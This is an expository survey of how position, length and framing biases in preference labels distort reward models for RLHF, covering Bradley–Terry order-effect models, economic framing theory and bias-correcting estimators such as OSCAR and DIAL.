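# Modeling position, length and framing biases in the preference data that train reward models

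## Preference labels as choices distorted by known biases

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model learns from preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator picked. The annotator may be a person or another language model. After training on many thousands of these labels, the reward model can predict which response in a new pair an annotator would favor.

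Annotators' choices depend on more than quality. They may favor a response because it appears first, is longer, or has headings and bullet points, and changing the wording of the question they are asked can change their answer. A reward model trained on these labels can learn to score length or layout as if it were quality, and RLHF then trains the language model to produce longer or more heavily formatted responses.

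One remedy is to add a separate term for each bias to the statistical model of choice, estimate the term, and then remove it. If the term describes the bias correctly, the rest of the model gives the value that the annotator's choices would have reflected without the bias. Economists had already worked out much of this logic for shoppers and survey respondents whose choices change with irrelevant details.

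### From labels to scores

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe the standard record in a preference dataset: a prompt x, two candidate responses y₁ and y₂, and a binary label for which of the two the annotator preferred. Turning a pile of such records into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on playing strengths and to its later formalization by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Writing r(y) for the reward of response y to the prompt at hand, the model is

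P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring y₁ equal its reward minus the other response's reward. When the rewards are equal, annotators choose each response half the time. If y₁'s reward is higher by 1, they choose y₁ about 73% of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

Training looks for the reward function r that makes the observed labels most probable. Each record contains a response the annotator chose and one the annotator rejected. Its loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training adjusts the parameters of r to reduce the total loss. The gradient of a record's loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is about 0.27 when the scores favor the chosen response by 1, and about 0.73 when they favor the rejected response by 1. Labels that contradict the current scores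 therefore move them most, and the effect is just as large when the contradiction comes from a bias.

Choice probabilities here depend only on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged, so, as Fang and colleagues note, comparisons determine the rewards only up to an additive constant. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, this constant can differ between prompts. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. If one response scores 3 higher than another, the odds that an annotator chooses it are about 20 to 1.

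One interpretation of the model's randomness is that each response has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the annotator chooses the response with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, this gives exactly the formula above. Liu and colleagues, writing about human annotators, instead treat the probability as the share of a population that prefers a response, and each label as the choice of one person drawn from that population. They also observe that developers of mainstream reward models have assumed, often without noticing, that labels follow the true preference probability.

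They replace that assumption with a model in which an annotator judges some records carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If the careful share is 80%, a true preference of 73% appears in the labels as 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 68%. The coin flips distort the labels by moving every probability toward one half, but they never turn a majority into a minority. A preference for long answers can reverse a majority because it always favors the longer answer.

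### The distorted-choice model

To represent pushes of this sort, add them to the log-odds. For a pair in which one response appears first and the other second,

log-odds(first chosen) = r(first) − r(second) + κ + c·(z(first) − z(second)).

Here r is the latent reward, the undistorted value behind the labels. The position term κ is the advantage of appearing first, and it is negative if annotators favor the second response. The variable z is a measurable attribute of a response, such as its length in hundreds of words, and the attribute coefficient c is the change in log-odds for each unit of difference in z. A second attribute, such as the number of bullet points, would have its own z and c. When κ = 0 and c = 0, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

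Suppose response B is better than response A by 0.5, A is 150 words longer, the length bias c is 0.4 per hundred words, and the position bias κ is 0.3. If A is shown first, the log-odds of choosing A are −0.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.4, so A wins about 60% of the time. Without the two biases it would win 38%. A developer who fitted the ordinary model to many such labels would conclude that A is the better response, and collecting more of them would increase the developer's confidence in that wrong conclusion.

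Statisticians have long used this structure. Fang and colleagues describe a family of "covariate-assisted" models, in which measured features of the contestants or the occasion add a linear term to the log-odds. Home-field advantage in sport is a special case. In preference labeling, appearing first corresponds to playing at home, and length is another covariate. If a neural network that reads the prompt and response replaces the linear term, the family also includes reward models.

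Adding the bias on the log-odds scale assumes that biases matter most in close calls. A κ of 0.5 raises a response's win rate from 50% to 62%, but from 95% to only 97%. This assumption seems plausible but need not hold for every bias. The model also simplifies by using one κ and one c for everybody. Fang and colleagues leave differences among the people making the comparisons out of most of their survey, because much of the statistical theory for them remains open.

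### What can change while the responses stay the same

The two bias terms look alike in the formula but differ in what an experimenter can do about them. Suppose the experimenter shows the same pair again with B first. The log-odds of choosing B are now 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.2, so A's log-odds are −0.2, down from 0.4 when A was first. Half of that drop is 0.3, which is κ. The average of A's two log-odds is 0.1, which doesn't depend on κ.

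The order of the responses and the phrasing of the question are display effects, which come from how the pair is presented or asked about and can change without altering either response. Length is a response attribute because changing it changes the response itself. If A is cut by 150 words to match B's length, the shorter version may lack something the reader needed.

The midpoint of 0.1 is A's lead in apparent quality (latent reward plus the attribute's contribution), which remains after swapping. It combines a latent deficit of 0.5 with a length bonus of 0.6. A reward function that included the whole length bonus would predict every choice equally well, so comparisons alone cannot determine how much of the lead to subtract.

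A longer response is sometimes better because it covers a case that the shorter one missed, whereas hardly anyone would argue that a response becomes better by appearing on the left. Treating all of c as bias would therefore remove credit for useful content, while treating none of it as bias would reward padding. Somebody has to decide how much an attribute should be worth, because this can't be determined from the labels.

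### Undoing a frame

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, describe the economic version of the problem using a hypothetical person whose choices contradict each other. This person always considers the options a, b and c in alphabetical order. Their choices fit the ranking c, a, b on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays. The problem is to determine whether they prefer a to c.

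Rubinstein and Salant answer that nobody can tell without a conjecture about why the days differ. One conjecture is satisficing: the person goes down the list and takes the first option that is good enough, or the best option if none is. The standard for "good enough" may vary from day to day. On Mondays only c meets it, while on Fridays a meets it as well and is chosen because it comes earlier in the alphabet. Given this conjecture, exactly one underlying ranking fits both days, c, a, b, so the person prefers c to a.

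The general method works the same way. They define a frame as a detail that influences choice although an observer can clearly see that it does not affect the chooser's welfare. The analyst conjectures a distortion function D, which lists all the rankings a person might display for each ranking they might truly hold. The analyst then keeps every true ranking that could have produced the whole record of behavior. If no ranking could have, the conjecture is false and the analyst has to find another.

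Two of their extensions closely resemble preference labeling. In one, a website highlights some products, and each highlighted product gets a bonus of unknown size. A product that wins without the highlight must therefore be better than the ones it beat. Similarly, if an annotator favors the first slot, a response that wins from the second must be better than the one it beat. In the other extension, a consumer multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements seen for it. Taking logarithms gives log value plus log number of advertisements, which is a latent reward plus a bias term that the analyst can calculate from the frame.

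Rubinstein and Salant's main framework contains no probabilities, but they suggest adding them. An analyst could then infer which underlying ranking most likely generated the data, and compare rival accounts of the distortion by how well they fit. Fitting r, κ and c to preference labels by maximum likelihood is an example of this approach.

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, compare this model-based approach with a "model-less" one. They argue for working from a model but also examine the problems with doing so. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* borrows their phrase to describe the task as finding a reliable "way to disrespect choice".

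A distortion model can reverse a conclusion that all the observed behavior supports. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person ranks four options twice, once as c, b, a, d and once as d, b, a, c. Both rankings put b above a, so a criterion that assumes no bias model would infer that the person prefers b to a. But if every mistaken reversal of two distant options also reverses everything between them, only two true rankings can produce both reports, and each has a above b. How far to trust this inference depends entirely on how good the reason is for believing that the person makes that kind of mistake.

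### A frame with a logit form

*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) gives a formal model of framing that is very close to the formula for preference labels. A frame is something like a recommendation or a best-seller badge. Each option x has a weight u(x) and gains a boost v(x) ≥ 0 when it carries the frame. In the F-Luce version, the probability of choosing an option is its weight, including any boost, divided by the sum of these weights over all options.

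Take two options and put the frame on x alone. The odds of choosing x are (u(x) + v(x))/u(y), so the log-odds are

log u(x) − log u(y) + log(1 + v(x)/u(x)).

If log u is the latent reward and "appears first" is the frame, the last term corresponds to κ. (If annotators favor the second slot, the second slot is the frame and κ is negative.) That term is the same for every response only when the boost is proportional to the weight, v = λu, a special case that Cheung and Masatlioglu discuss. It then equals log(1 + λ), and a λ of 0.35 gives the κ of 0.3 in the earlier example. They also discuss a boost of constant size. A constant boost of 0.35 adds 0.30 to the log-odds of a response with weight 1 but only 0.08 for a response with weight 4, so the first slot would help weak responses most, a pattern that a single κ cannot represent.

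Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that an analyst can recover all the weights and boosts, up to a common scale, from choices with no frame and choices with each option framed by itself. A labeling screen has no frameless condition, since some response always comes first. For a prompt with two responses, the two display orders give two log-odds, but there are three unknowns: the gap in reward and a separate boost for each response. A practical reason to accept the restriction to one κ is that it reduces the unknowns to two.

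Another strength of models of this kind is that choice data can refute them. Cheung and Masatlioglu give the example of a product *a* that 70% of consumers choose when nothing is framed, 45% when either one of its two rivals is framed, and 10% when both are. Their general model assumes that framing a product raises consumers' valuations of it, so anyone who leaves *a* when both rivals are framed would also leave when only the rival they find more tempting is framed. Each rival alone draws away 25% of consumers, so together they can draw away at most 50%. This means *a* should keep at least 20%, and no mixture of such consumers can produce the 10%.

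### A stable reward and a known distortion

Rubinstein and Salant explicitly assume that an individual has underlying preferences that reflect welfare, and that irrelevant details systematically distort them. For preference labels, this means assuming that the latent reward is the same in every display and that the analyst knows the form of the distortion, even if its size must be estimated from data.

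Some economists reject the idea that stable preferences underlie biased choices. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden examine the practice of treating people as if they had an inner rational agent with consistent, context-independent preferences, which psychological factors distort when they choose. They find this approach problematic both as psychology and as philosophy. If a person has no preference between two responses until seeing them in some order, correcting for the effect of order does not reveal one.

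Besides stability, the Bradley–Terry model requires a single score for each response. Fang and colleagues point to cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, which no set of scores can reproduce. Four responses to one prompt have six pairwise probabilities, but the model has only three free parameters to fit them. Including κ and c doesn't help, because κ depends only on the slot and c·z only adds to each response's score.

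Annotators also disagree with one another, and Liu and colleagues stress that human annotators may do so legitimately, which leaves many pairs without a true label. Suppose half the annotators put response A ahead by 3 and half put it behind by 1. The average lead is 1, which would give A 73% of the choices. In fact A gets about 61%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.45, and this matches neither group's lead nor the average of the two. In such a case, the fitted r summarizes the combined choices of annotators who disagree. When the annotator is a language model, it is even harder to say whose preference r might represent. The safest reading is probably that r represents only the part of the model's judgments that stays the same when the display changes.

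The ranking inferred from the Monday and Friday choices depends on the assumed form of the distortion. Satisficing implied that c beats a. Rubinstein and Salant's other main conjecture is small errors, which can swap only options that are neighbors in the true ranking. Under that conjecture, the same choices are consistent with both the ranking c, a, b and the ranking a, c, b, so they don't determine whether c beats a.

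Good fit is also not enough to choose between models that give different welfare estimates. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) compares a model in which consumers weigh every good but differ in taste with one in which they share one taste and ignore any good above a personal price limit. For choices between two goods, the limited-attention model can explain any data that the standard varied-taste model can, but the varied-taste model gives smaller welfare losses when prices rise.

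A position bias can raise the same difficulty. If annotators choose the first response 60% of the time when the two are equally good, the cause could be a constant κ of about 0.41, or one label in five could come from somebody who clicks the first response without reading. When the second response is better by 2, the first wins 17% of the time under the constant κ and 30% of the time with the inattentive clickers. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two explanations using only evenly matched pairs, but they can by collecting repeated labels, in both orders, on pairs of clearly unequal quality. With the inattentive clickers, the probabilities that the first response wins in each order add up to 1.2 for every pair, whereas under a constant κ the sum shrinks toward 1 as the gap in quality grows.

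## Position: estimating and removing the effect of display order

Position is the easiest of these biases to measure because swapping two responses on a labeling screen changes their order without changing either text. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to include within-pair order effects, and recent work on language models uses almost the same structure.

### The order-effect model

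The classical form multiplies where the log-odds formula adds. Give each response a positive worth w = e^r. The odds that an annotator chooses the first response are then

odds(first chosen) = e^κ × w(first) / w(second).

Taking logarithms gives r(first) − r(second) + κ, which is the distorted-choice model with position as its only bias. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out this equivalence and builds its estimator on it. If κ is 0.5, being shown first multiplies a response's odds of being chosen by 1.65 in every pair, regardless of the responses' quality.

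Varying the order makes it possible to estimate κ separately from the reward gap, because swapping two responses reverses the sign of κ in the log-odds without changing the gap. As in the earlier swapping example, κ is half of a response's log-odds when shown first minus its log-odds when shown second, and the gap is half their sum. If that response is always shown first, the labels can be used to estimate only the gap plus κ, and any two values with the same total fit the labels equally well.

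We can also estimate κ without estimating the gaps. An annotator judges many pairs, each in both orders, and we count how often they pick the first slot both times and how often they pick the second slot both times. For a pair with gap Δ, the probabilities of these two outcomes are σ(κ + Δ)σ(κ − Δ) and σ(−κ − Δ)σ(−κ + Δ). Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, their ratio is e^(κ+Δ) × e^(κ−Δ) = e^(2κ). The gap cancels, so we can estimate κ as half the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs. This method assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgment, which fails if a person remembers their earlier choice or a language model misreads a response the same way both times.

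### Which data identify κ

Not every pair needs both orders. Take three responses to one prompt and show each pair only once, always in alphabetical order. The log-odds for the response in the first slot are

r(A) − r(B) + κ, r(B) − r(C) + κ and r(A) − r(C) + κ.

Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves κ. Cai and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons identify an annotator's κ and rewards exactly when the comparisons link all the items and contain at least one closed loop around which the order effects do not cancel. The shortest such loop is a pair shown in both orders.

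The rule fails when a team compares an old system with a new one and always puts the new system's response second, which can easily happen in practice. Raising the reward of every old response by 0.5 and lowering κ by 0.5 then leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Collecting more labels in the same layout doesn't help, because they have the same ambiguity.

Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and annotators see them in one order, so the comparisons within a prompt can't form a loop. Random order still allows a test for position bias, because the better response appears first about half the time and a first-slot win rate away from 50% must come from position. The size of κ is harder to estimate. If every pair had a gap of 2 and κ were 0.5, the first slot would win about 55% of the time, which is only 0.21 in log-odds, because position rarely changes the outcome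 of a lopsided comparison. To recover the 0.5, an analyst needs repeated labels in both orders or a reward model that predicts the gaps well enough to account for them.

### Letting κ vary

A single κ for all annotators is clearly wrong when the annotators are language models. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 models compare answers to 50 questions, with every pair shown in both orders, and recorded how often each model picked the same slot twice. GPT-4 picked the first slot twice in 17% of pairs and the second slot twice in 6%, which by the shortcut above gives a κ of about 0.5. InstructGPT favored the second slot (14% and 24%, or a κ of about −0.3). Falcon picked the first slot twice in 74% of pairs, and Baize picked the second slot twice in 95%. These models are old now, but their biases differ enough in size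 and direction to justify giving each model annotator its own κ. In a pooled estimate, opposite biases would offset each other, and the result would not describe any of the models.

κ may also depend on the prompt. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, write the log-odds as a difference of two prompt-specific scores plus a position bias b(x), where x is the prompt. One can imagine why it would vary: after two long answers, a reader may remember the second much better than the first, and after two one-line answers there is little to forget. With enough labels in both orders, each prompt supplies its own two equations for its own gap and its own b(x), so this extra freedom costs data but creates no new ambiguity.

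The same holds if κ depends on the size of the gap. Half the difference between the two log-odds then gives the slot advantage for that pair, and half their sum still gives the gap. This works as long as the slot helps either response by the same amount, which isn't true in the constant-boost version of Cheung and Masatlioglu's model.

If each pair is labeled in only one order, any of these variants requires assuming a form for κ, such as one value per annotator or a value that shrinks smoothly as the gap grows. The estimate then depends substantially on that assumption, and the labels may provide little evidence to test it.

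### What human labels show

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report that human annotators leaned toward the second response. Three to five people independently judged two responses to each prompt. They rated each response on several five-point scales, then chose one of six options from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could declare both responses invalid but couldn't call a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each task and rounded the result. The result favored Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The other 22% averaged out to zero because annotators disagreed.

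If position caused the whole difference, κ would be about log(36.5/41.6) = −0.13, which would lower the first response's chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 47%. This estimate may understate the effect, because lopsided pairs dilute it, as in the example above, or overstate it, because combining three people's answers into one verdict can magnify a small lean they share.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Annotators may have favored whichever response they read last, or stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. In the latter case, part of the −0.13 reflects quality, and subtracting it would be a mistake. The separate helpfulness ratings have a similar tilt, with Response 2 ahead in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. These ratings don't establish a real difference in quality, because the same annotators saw both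 responses when rating them, and a habit of favoring the later one could have affected the ratings too.

Among slight preferences, Response 1 won 14.8% of tasks and Response 2 won 18.5%, a log ratio of −0.22. Among stronger preferences, the shares were 21.7% and 23.1%, a log ratio of −0.06. A constant κ or a uniform quality advantage for the second slot would shift every comparison by the same amount, which would ordinarily tilt strong preferences at least as much as slight ones. The pattern fits better with people who couldn't call a tie and favored the response they had just read when the two were close, which amounts to a κ that shrinks as the gap grows. This evidence is weak because it rests on two ratios, and only relabeling a sample of the same pairs in the opposite order could confirm the explanation.

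Koo and colleagues also ran their order test on people, using 750 pairs and 75 annotators. The human score was 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the language model Vicuna. A score of 0.20 could reflect some inconsistency without any position preference, because someone who flipped a coin every time would pick the first slot twice in about 25% of pairs. Distinguishing position preference from inconsistency requires the shares for both slots, but the published human figure is only the larger one. The size of κ would be about 0.05 if the smaller share was 0.18, and about 0.7 if it was 0.05.

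The human evidence is limited. It suggests a position effect that is small compared with that of some model annotators, but neither study gives a clean estimate of κ for people.

### Randomizing, averaging or fitting

To address position bias, developers commonly randomize which response appears first, collect a label in each order and average the two, or record the order and fit the order effect κ. Randomizing is the cheapest and stops the bias from favoring any particular response, but the bias remains in the labels.

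Suppose response A's true reward is 1 higher than response B's, and annotators see the two in random order. The share of labels that favor A is then the average of its win rates in the two positions. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels estimates the reward gap as the log-odds of that average.

| κ | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Fitted gap (true gap 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
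| 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.45 |

With a bias of the size in HelpSteer2-Preference, ignoring κ has almost no effect on the fitted gap. With κ = 2, which is realistic for a strongly biased model annotator, the fitted gap is less than half its true size because σ flattens toward 0 and 1. The first slot raises A's win rate only from 73% to 95%, while the second lowers it from 73% to 27%, so the average over the two orders falls below 73%.

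The loss of scale matters in RLHF because developers usually balance reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling that penalty.

The compression still keeps gaps in order when the same κ applies throughout. A response's average win rate is exactly 50% at a gap of zero and rises with every increase in the gap, so the better response still wins most of the time. This ordering holds for each pair's win rate, but it breaks down in several ways once scores are computed from those win rates.

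When κ differs between annotators, the smaller of two true gaps can look larger. For example, a true gap of 1 judged by an annotator with κ = 2 comes out as 0.45, while a true gap of 0.6 judged by an annotator without position bias comes out as 0.6.

Uneven compression causes another problem. With κ = 2, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.05 and a true gap of 4 becomes 2.74. If three responses have rewards 4, 2 and 0, the two adjacent gaps add up to 2.10, but the gap between the first and last is 2.74, so no set of scores can match all three gaps. Cai and colleagues make the general point that order-averaged choices usually don't follow a Bradley–Terry model even when the underlying choices do.

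This can reverse a ranking when annotators compare only some of the pairs. Suppose response B has a true lead of 4 over C, but annotators compared each only with a third response halfway between them, so B's fitted lead is 1.05 + 1.05 = 2.10. Response D has a true lead of 3.6 over C, and annotators compared those two directly, which gives a fitted lead of 2.37. D now ranks above B although B is better. The problem doesn't arise when annotators compare every pair equally often, but reward models learn from scattered pairs across many prompts, so it can affect them.

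Finally, display order may be correlated with quality. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculate a case in which κ = 1 and the better response appears first in only 40% of comparisons. Without a position term, the fitted effect of quality is 53% of its true size, and including the term recovers the full effect.

Averaging two labels per pair, one in each display order, balances order exactly within each pair, whereas randomization balances it only in expectation. It also shows how often an annotator contradicts themselves. But it does not reduce the compression. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this remedy with language models as annotators. For each pair, it averages the probability that a model assigns to a response across the two orders, then fits Bradley–Terry models to the averages. With κ = 2 and a gap of 1, the two probabilities are 95.3% and 26.9%,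 which average to the same 61.1%.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities fixes this. The log-odds of 95.3% and 26.9% are 3 and −1, which average to 1. The Bradley–Terry version of Frauen and colleagues' ranking score uses this average, and they show that it recovers the underlying scores even when the position bias differs from prompt to prompt. The method needs probabilities, which a language model can often supply directly. A person supplies a single choice, whose log-odds would be infinite, so human labels require estimating the probabilities first.

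Some teams might prefer to keep only the pairs on which both orders agree. If the two judgments are independent, the odds under the model that A rather than B is the consistent winner are e^(2Δ). Position drops out, but every fitted gap is twice its true size. The filter is also wasteful, discarding about 71% of pairs when κ = 2 and the true gap is 1.

Fitting κ avoids both distortions. During training, each record's predicted log-odds are the reward difference plus κ if the chosen response came first, or minus κ if it came second. After training, the developer drops κ and keeps the reward function. This works with one label per pair if κ can be identified from the data. Randomizing the display order makes that much more likely, so it is best to randomize the order as well as fit κ.

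Estimating the effect of display order mainly requires a dataset that records which response appeared first. Liu and colleagues warn that relabeling the preferred response as "A" erases this information. The common format with one "chosen" and one "rejected" response also erases it unless the dataset has a column for the original order.

Fitting κ can't recover information lost to the bias. If the first response wins 95% of the time almost regardless of what it contains, most labels carry little information about quality. For a gap of 1 under κ = 2, an analyst who already knows κ needs about 1.6 times as many labels to reach the same precision as with an unbiased annotator.

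### Scoring one response or reading both

A standard reward model can't have a position bias of its own because it scores each response separately and its input doesn't include the response's position. Swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the score difference. If annotators see responses in random order, their position preference only adds noise to the labels and shrinks the gaps between the model's scores. But if position is correlated with content, the model can learn a bias toward that content. For example, if the second response tends to be longer and annotators favor the second response, the model can learn to reward length.

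An evaluator that reads both responses together can give a different answer for A followed by B than for B followed by A. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes such an evaluator, a small network that read a language model's internal states for two replies and predicted which one a person had preferred. It was trained on 50,000 human-labeled pairs, with the order of the replies randomized. Even so, in 75.8% of test pairs it preferred the first reply in both orders.

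An earlier version of the work missed the network's bias toward the first slot because the test always put the preferred reply there. Rerunning that test gave an accuracy of 94.9%, but accuracy fell to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. When Kirin combined each pair's scores from the two orders to cancel this bias, the network picked the preferred reply in 64.7% of pairs.

Kirin separates the influence of content from that of order with the same arithmetic that separates κ from the gap. Half the difference between the scores in the two orders is the content part, and half their sum is the order part. In the affected version of the network, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part.

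This bias did not come from the human annotators. Display order was random during training, so the preferred reply appeared first about half the time and the labels did not reward favoring that position. The average order part was 0.53 after one pass through the training data, 1.26 after two, 0.83 after three, and close to zero after four and five. Accuracy based on the combined scores hardly changed, rising from 63.7% to 65.3%. A developer who stopped after the second pass would have had an evaluator with a strong position preference. The finished evaluator therefore still needs to be tested in both orders, even when the training data is randomized.

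Forcing the score to reverse when the two replies swap places guarantees that display order does not bias it. Kirin trained a second network this way, averaging over both orders within the model, and compared it with one that scored each reply separately. The paired network was right on 65.6% of held-out pairs and the separate one on 64.9%, a difference of 0.7 points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4). On this one dataset and family of models, scoring replies separately reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all.

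### Estimators for model annotators

When several language models label the same data, each has its own position term and its own responsiveness to quality. OSCAR estimates both. For annotator k, the log-odds of choosing the first response are

γ_k × (s(first) − s(second)) + κ_k,

plus terms for length and for whether a response comes from the annotator's own model family. The sensitivity γ_k measures how strongly a difference in quality moves that annotator. Here s is the score of a whole system that produced many responses, since the aim is to rank systems, and not the score of a single response as in a reward model.

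Leaving out κ_k makes a position-biased annotator look less sensitive to quality differences than they are. Liu and colleagues show that when the responses are close in quality and both orders are equally common, the fitted sensitivity is 1 − D² times the true one. Here D is the share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices when the responses are equally good, which equals tanh(κ_k/2). An annotator who picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so the fitted sensitivity is only 36% of the true one. This is the compression shown in the table near a gap of zero, and averaging the two orders does not remove it.

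They tested the formula on existing labels from 18 model annotators. They estimated position effects and system scores on 594 questions, then measured each annotator's sensitivity on 198 others, with and without the position term. For the 15 annotators with usable ratios, the observed shrinkage followed 1 − D² closely, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms. Including the position term raised the measured sensitivity of 14 of the 15, but only six of the increases were statistically clear.

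Accounting for position can change which annotators seem trustworthy. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with 20 model annotators, Mixtral-8x7B had the second-lowest sensitivity without a position term and rose to 15th place with one. A developer who dropped the three least sensitive annotators based on the first ranking would have discarded it for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues cite a similar problem in crowdsourcing, where a standard method for estimating workers' reliability can treat biased workers as random responders. Even with a position term, one DeepSeek model had zero sensitivity. It picked the first response in more than 99% of swapped comparisons, so its labels provide almost no information about quality.

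Across four datasets, adding position terms cut the error in predicting held-out labels by 14–23%, more than adding length or family terms did. This result mostly confirms that model annotators have position preferences. Comparison with human judgments is a better test of whether the corrected scores are more useful, and the gains there were modest. On six systems from the MT-Bench benchmark, the uncorrected scores put claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4. The corrected scores reversed the two and matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes. The error in predicting individual votes fell by about 1.5%.

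DIAL addresses the remaining gap between model and human preferences. Cai and colleagues give each model annotator its own full set of scores and its own κ. After removing κ, they extract the preferences that the annotators share and use a small number of human comparisons to adjust them. The order of these steps matters because removing position bias reveals what a language model prefers apart from display order, which may still differ from what people prefer.

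Ranking 20 systems from human labels alone requires estimating 19 free numbers, whereas scaling the models' consensus to fit human choices requires only one. But if the consensus points in the wrong direction, more human labels can't correct an estimate that has to follow it. DIAL therefore includes a weight that shifts reliance from the model labels to the human ones, set to the value that best predicts human comparisons left out of the fit.

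Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 models, with every comparison in both orders. They then unbalanced the display order by keeping only 5% of comparisons in swapped order, and in a harsher test they also added eight artificial annotators that responded only to position. Methods with a κ for each annotator stayed stable. A pooled model that ignored order performed markedly worse with the unbalanced order, and worse still with the artificial annotators.

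### Order across a labeling session

Besides display order within a pair, the order in which annotators see successive items matters, because earlier items can influence later judgments. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) reviews evidence from settings where human judges score candidates one at a time. In figure skating, performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average. Court and loan decisions tended to be the opposite of the decision just before.

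Their model assumes that judges rate candidates on a relative scale they are still learning. The score of the candidate in position t depends on t and on how that candidate ranks among those seen so far, plus noise. The best of three candidates gets a different score from the best of thirty, because early on the judge knows little about the field. To correct for this, they use each score to estimate the candidate's rank among the earlier ones, then insert the candidate at that rank in a running list. They argue that randomizing the order is fair on average, but that a single competition has only one order, in which someone must still go first.

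Pairwise labels avoid part of this problem. If an annotator becomes stricter over an afternoon, the change applies to both responses and cancels out in the comparison. The HelpSteer2-Preference procedure is a partial exception because annotators scored each response on its own before comparing them. If they scored Response 1 first, the general tendency for later candidates to do better could have contributed to Response 2's lead.

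A habit involving slots wouldn't cancel out. For example, someone who has just chosen the first response four times in a row may feel that the second is due. One could add a term to the log-odds for the slot chosen on the previous screen, or let κ drift with the time spent labeling. Both require a record of who labeled what and in which sequence. Wang and Pananjady's evidence comes from scores rather than pairwise choices, so it is still unknown how large these effects are in preference labels. They don't arise when a language model judges each pair in a fresh context, because the model has no earlier screens to react to.

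## Length: how it enters human comparisons and how it is estimated

Unlike display order, length can't be changed without changing the response itself. Most estimates of the length coefficient c therefore come from responses that already differ in length, and these usually differ in quality too.

### How often people choose the longer response

The simplest statistic would be the share of pairs in which the longer response won. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a collection of Chinese preference data, reports a related statistic, the average length of chosen and rejected responses.

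| Annotators and data | Comparisons | Chosen (characters) | Rejected (characters) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, benchmark, open-source prompts | 7,838 | 437.5 | 454.0 | −3.6% |
| People, benchmark, real user instructions | 9,762 | 437.0 | 446.4 | −2.1% |
| People, training set | 37,618 | 440.2 | 432.8 | +1.7% |
| GPT-4o, training set | 332,370 | 457.9 | 394.2 | +16.2% |

The responses people chose were about as long as those they rejected. The ones GPT-4o chose were 16% longer, even though it was instructed not to let length affect its judgment.

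These averages don't show how often the longer response won, because one pair with a huge difference in length can outweigh many with small ones. Suppose people chose a response that was 100 characters longer in nine pairs out of ten, and one that was 1,000 characters shorter in the tenth. The chosen responses would then be 10 characters shorter on average than the rejected ones.

The best human evidence here on how often the longer response wins is indirect. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, imply a rate of about 55% when the two models are equally strong. This figure comes from the regression described below and depends on an assumption about its units.

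### The Cheems annotation study

The human labels in CHEEMS came from 29 professional annotators, all with bachelor's degrees, who could use any tools they needed to check facts. For each benchmark prompt, Wen and colleagues collected five responses from various language models and created five tasks, each comparing three of the responses. The annotators scored each response from 0 to 5 on harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness, compared responses with equal scores directly, and combined the results into a ranking. Two people annotated each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed any discrepancies, and more senior teams settled those that remained. Reviewers then checked samples of the work.

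Wen and colleagues plotted how often annotators chose a response against how much longer it was than its rival. Both people and GPT-4o tended to favor the longer response when the difference was moderate, but people tended to favor the shorter one when it was very large. People showed no significant position preference, whereas GPT-4o generally favored responses placed later. They say that none of these preferences was very pronounced, and they give the length pattern as curves, without a fitted coefficient.

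The reversal may explain why the human averages in the table differ in sign. Wen and colleagues used automatic rules to catch abnormally long responses when they built the training set, but they describe no such rule for the benchmark. If the benchmark kept more very long responses and people rejected them, that could explain why its rejected responses are longer on average than its chosen ones.

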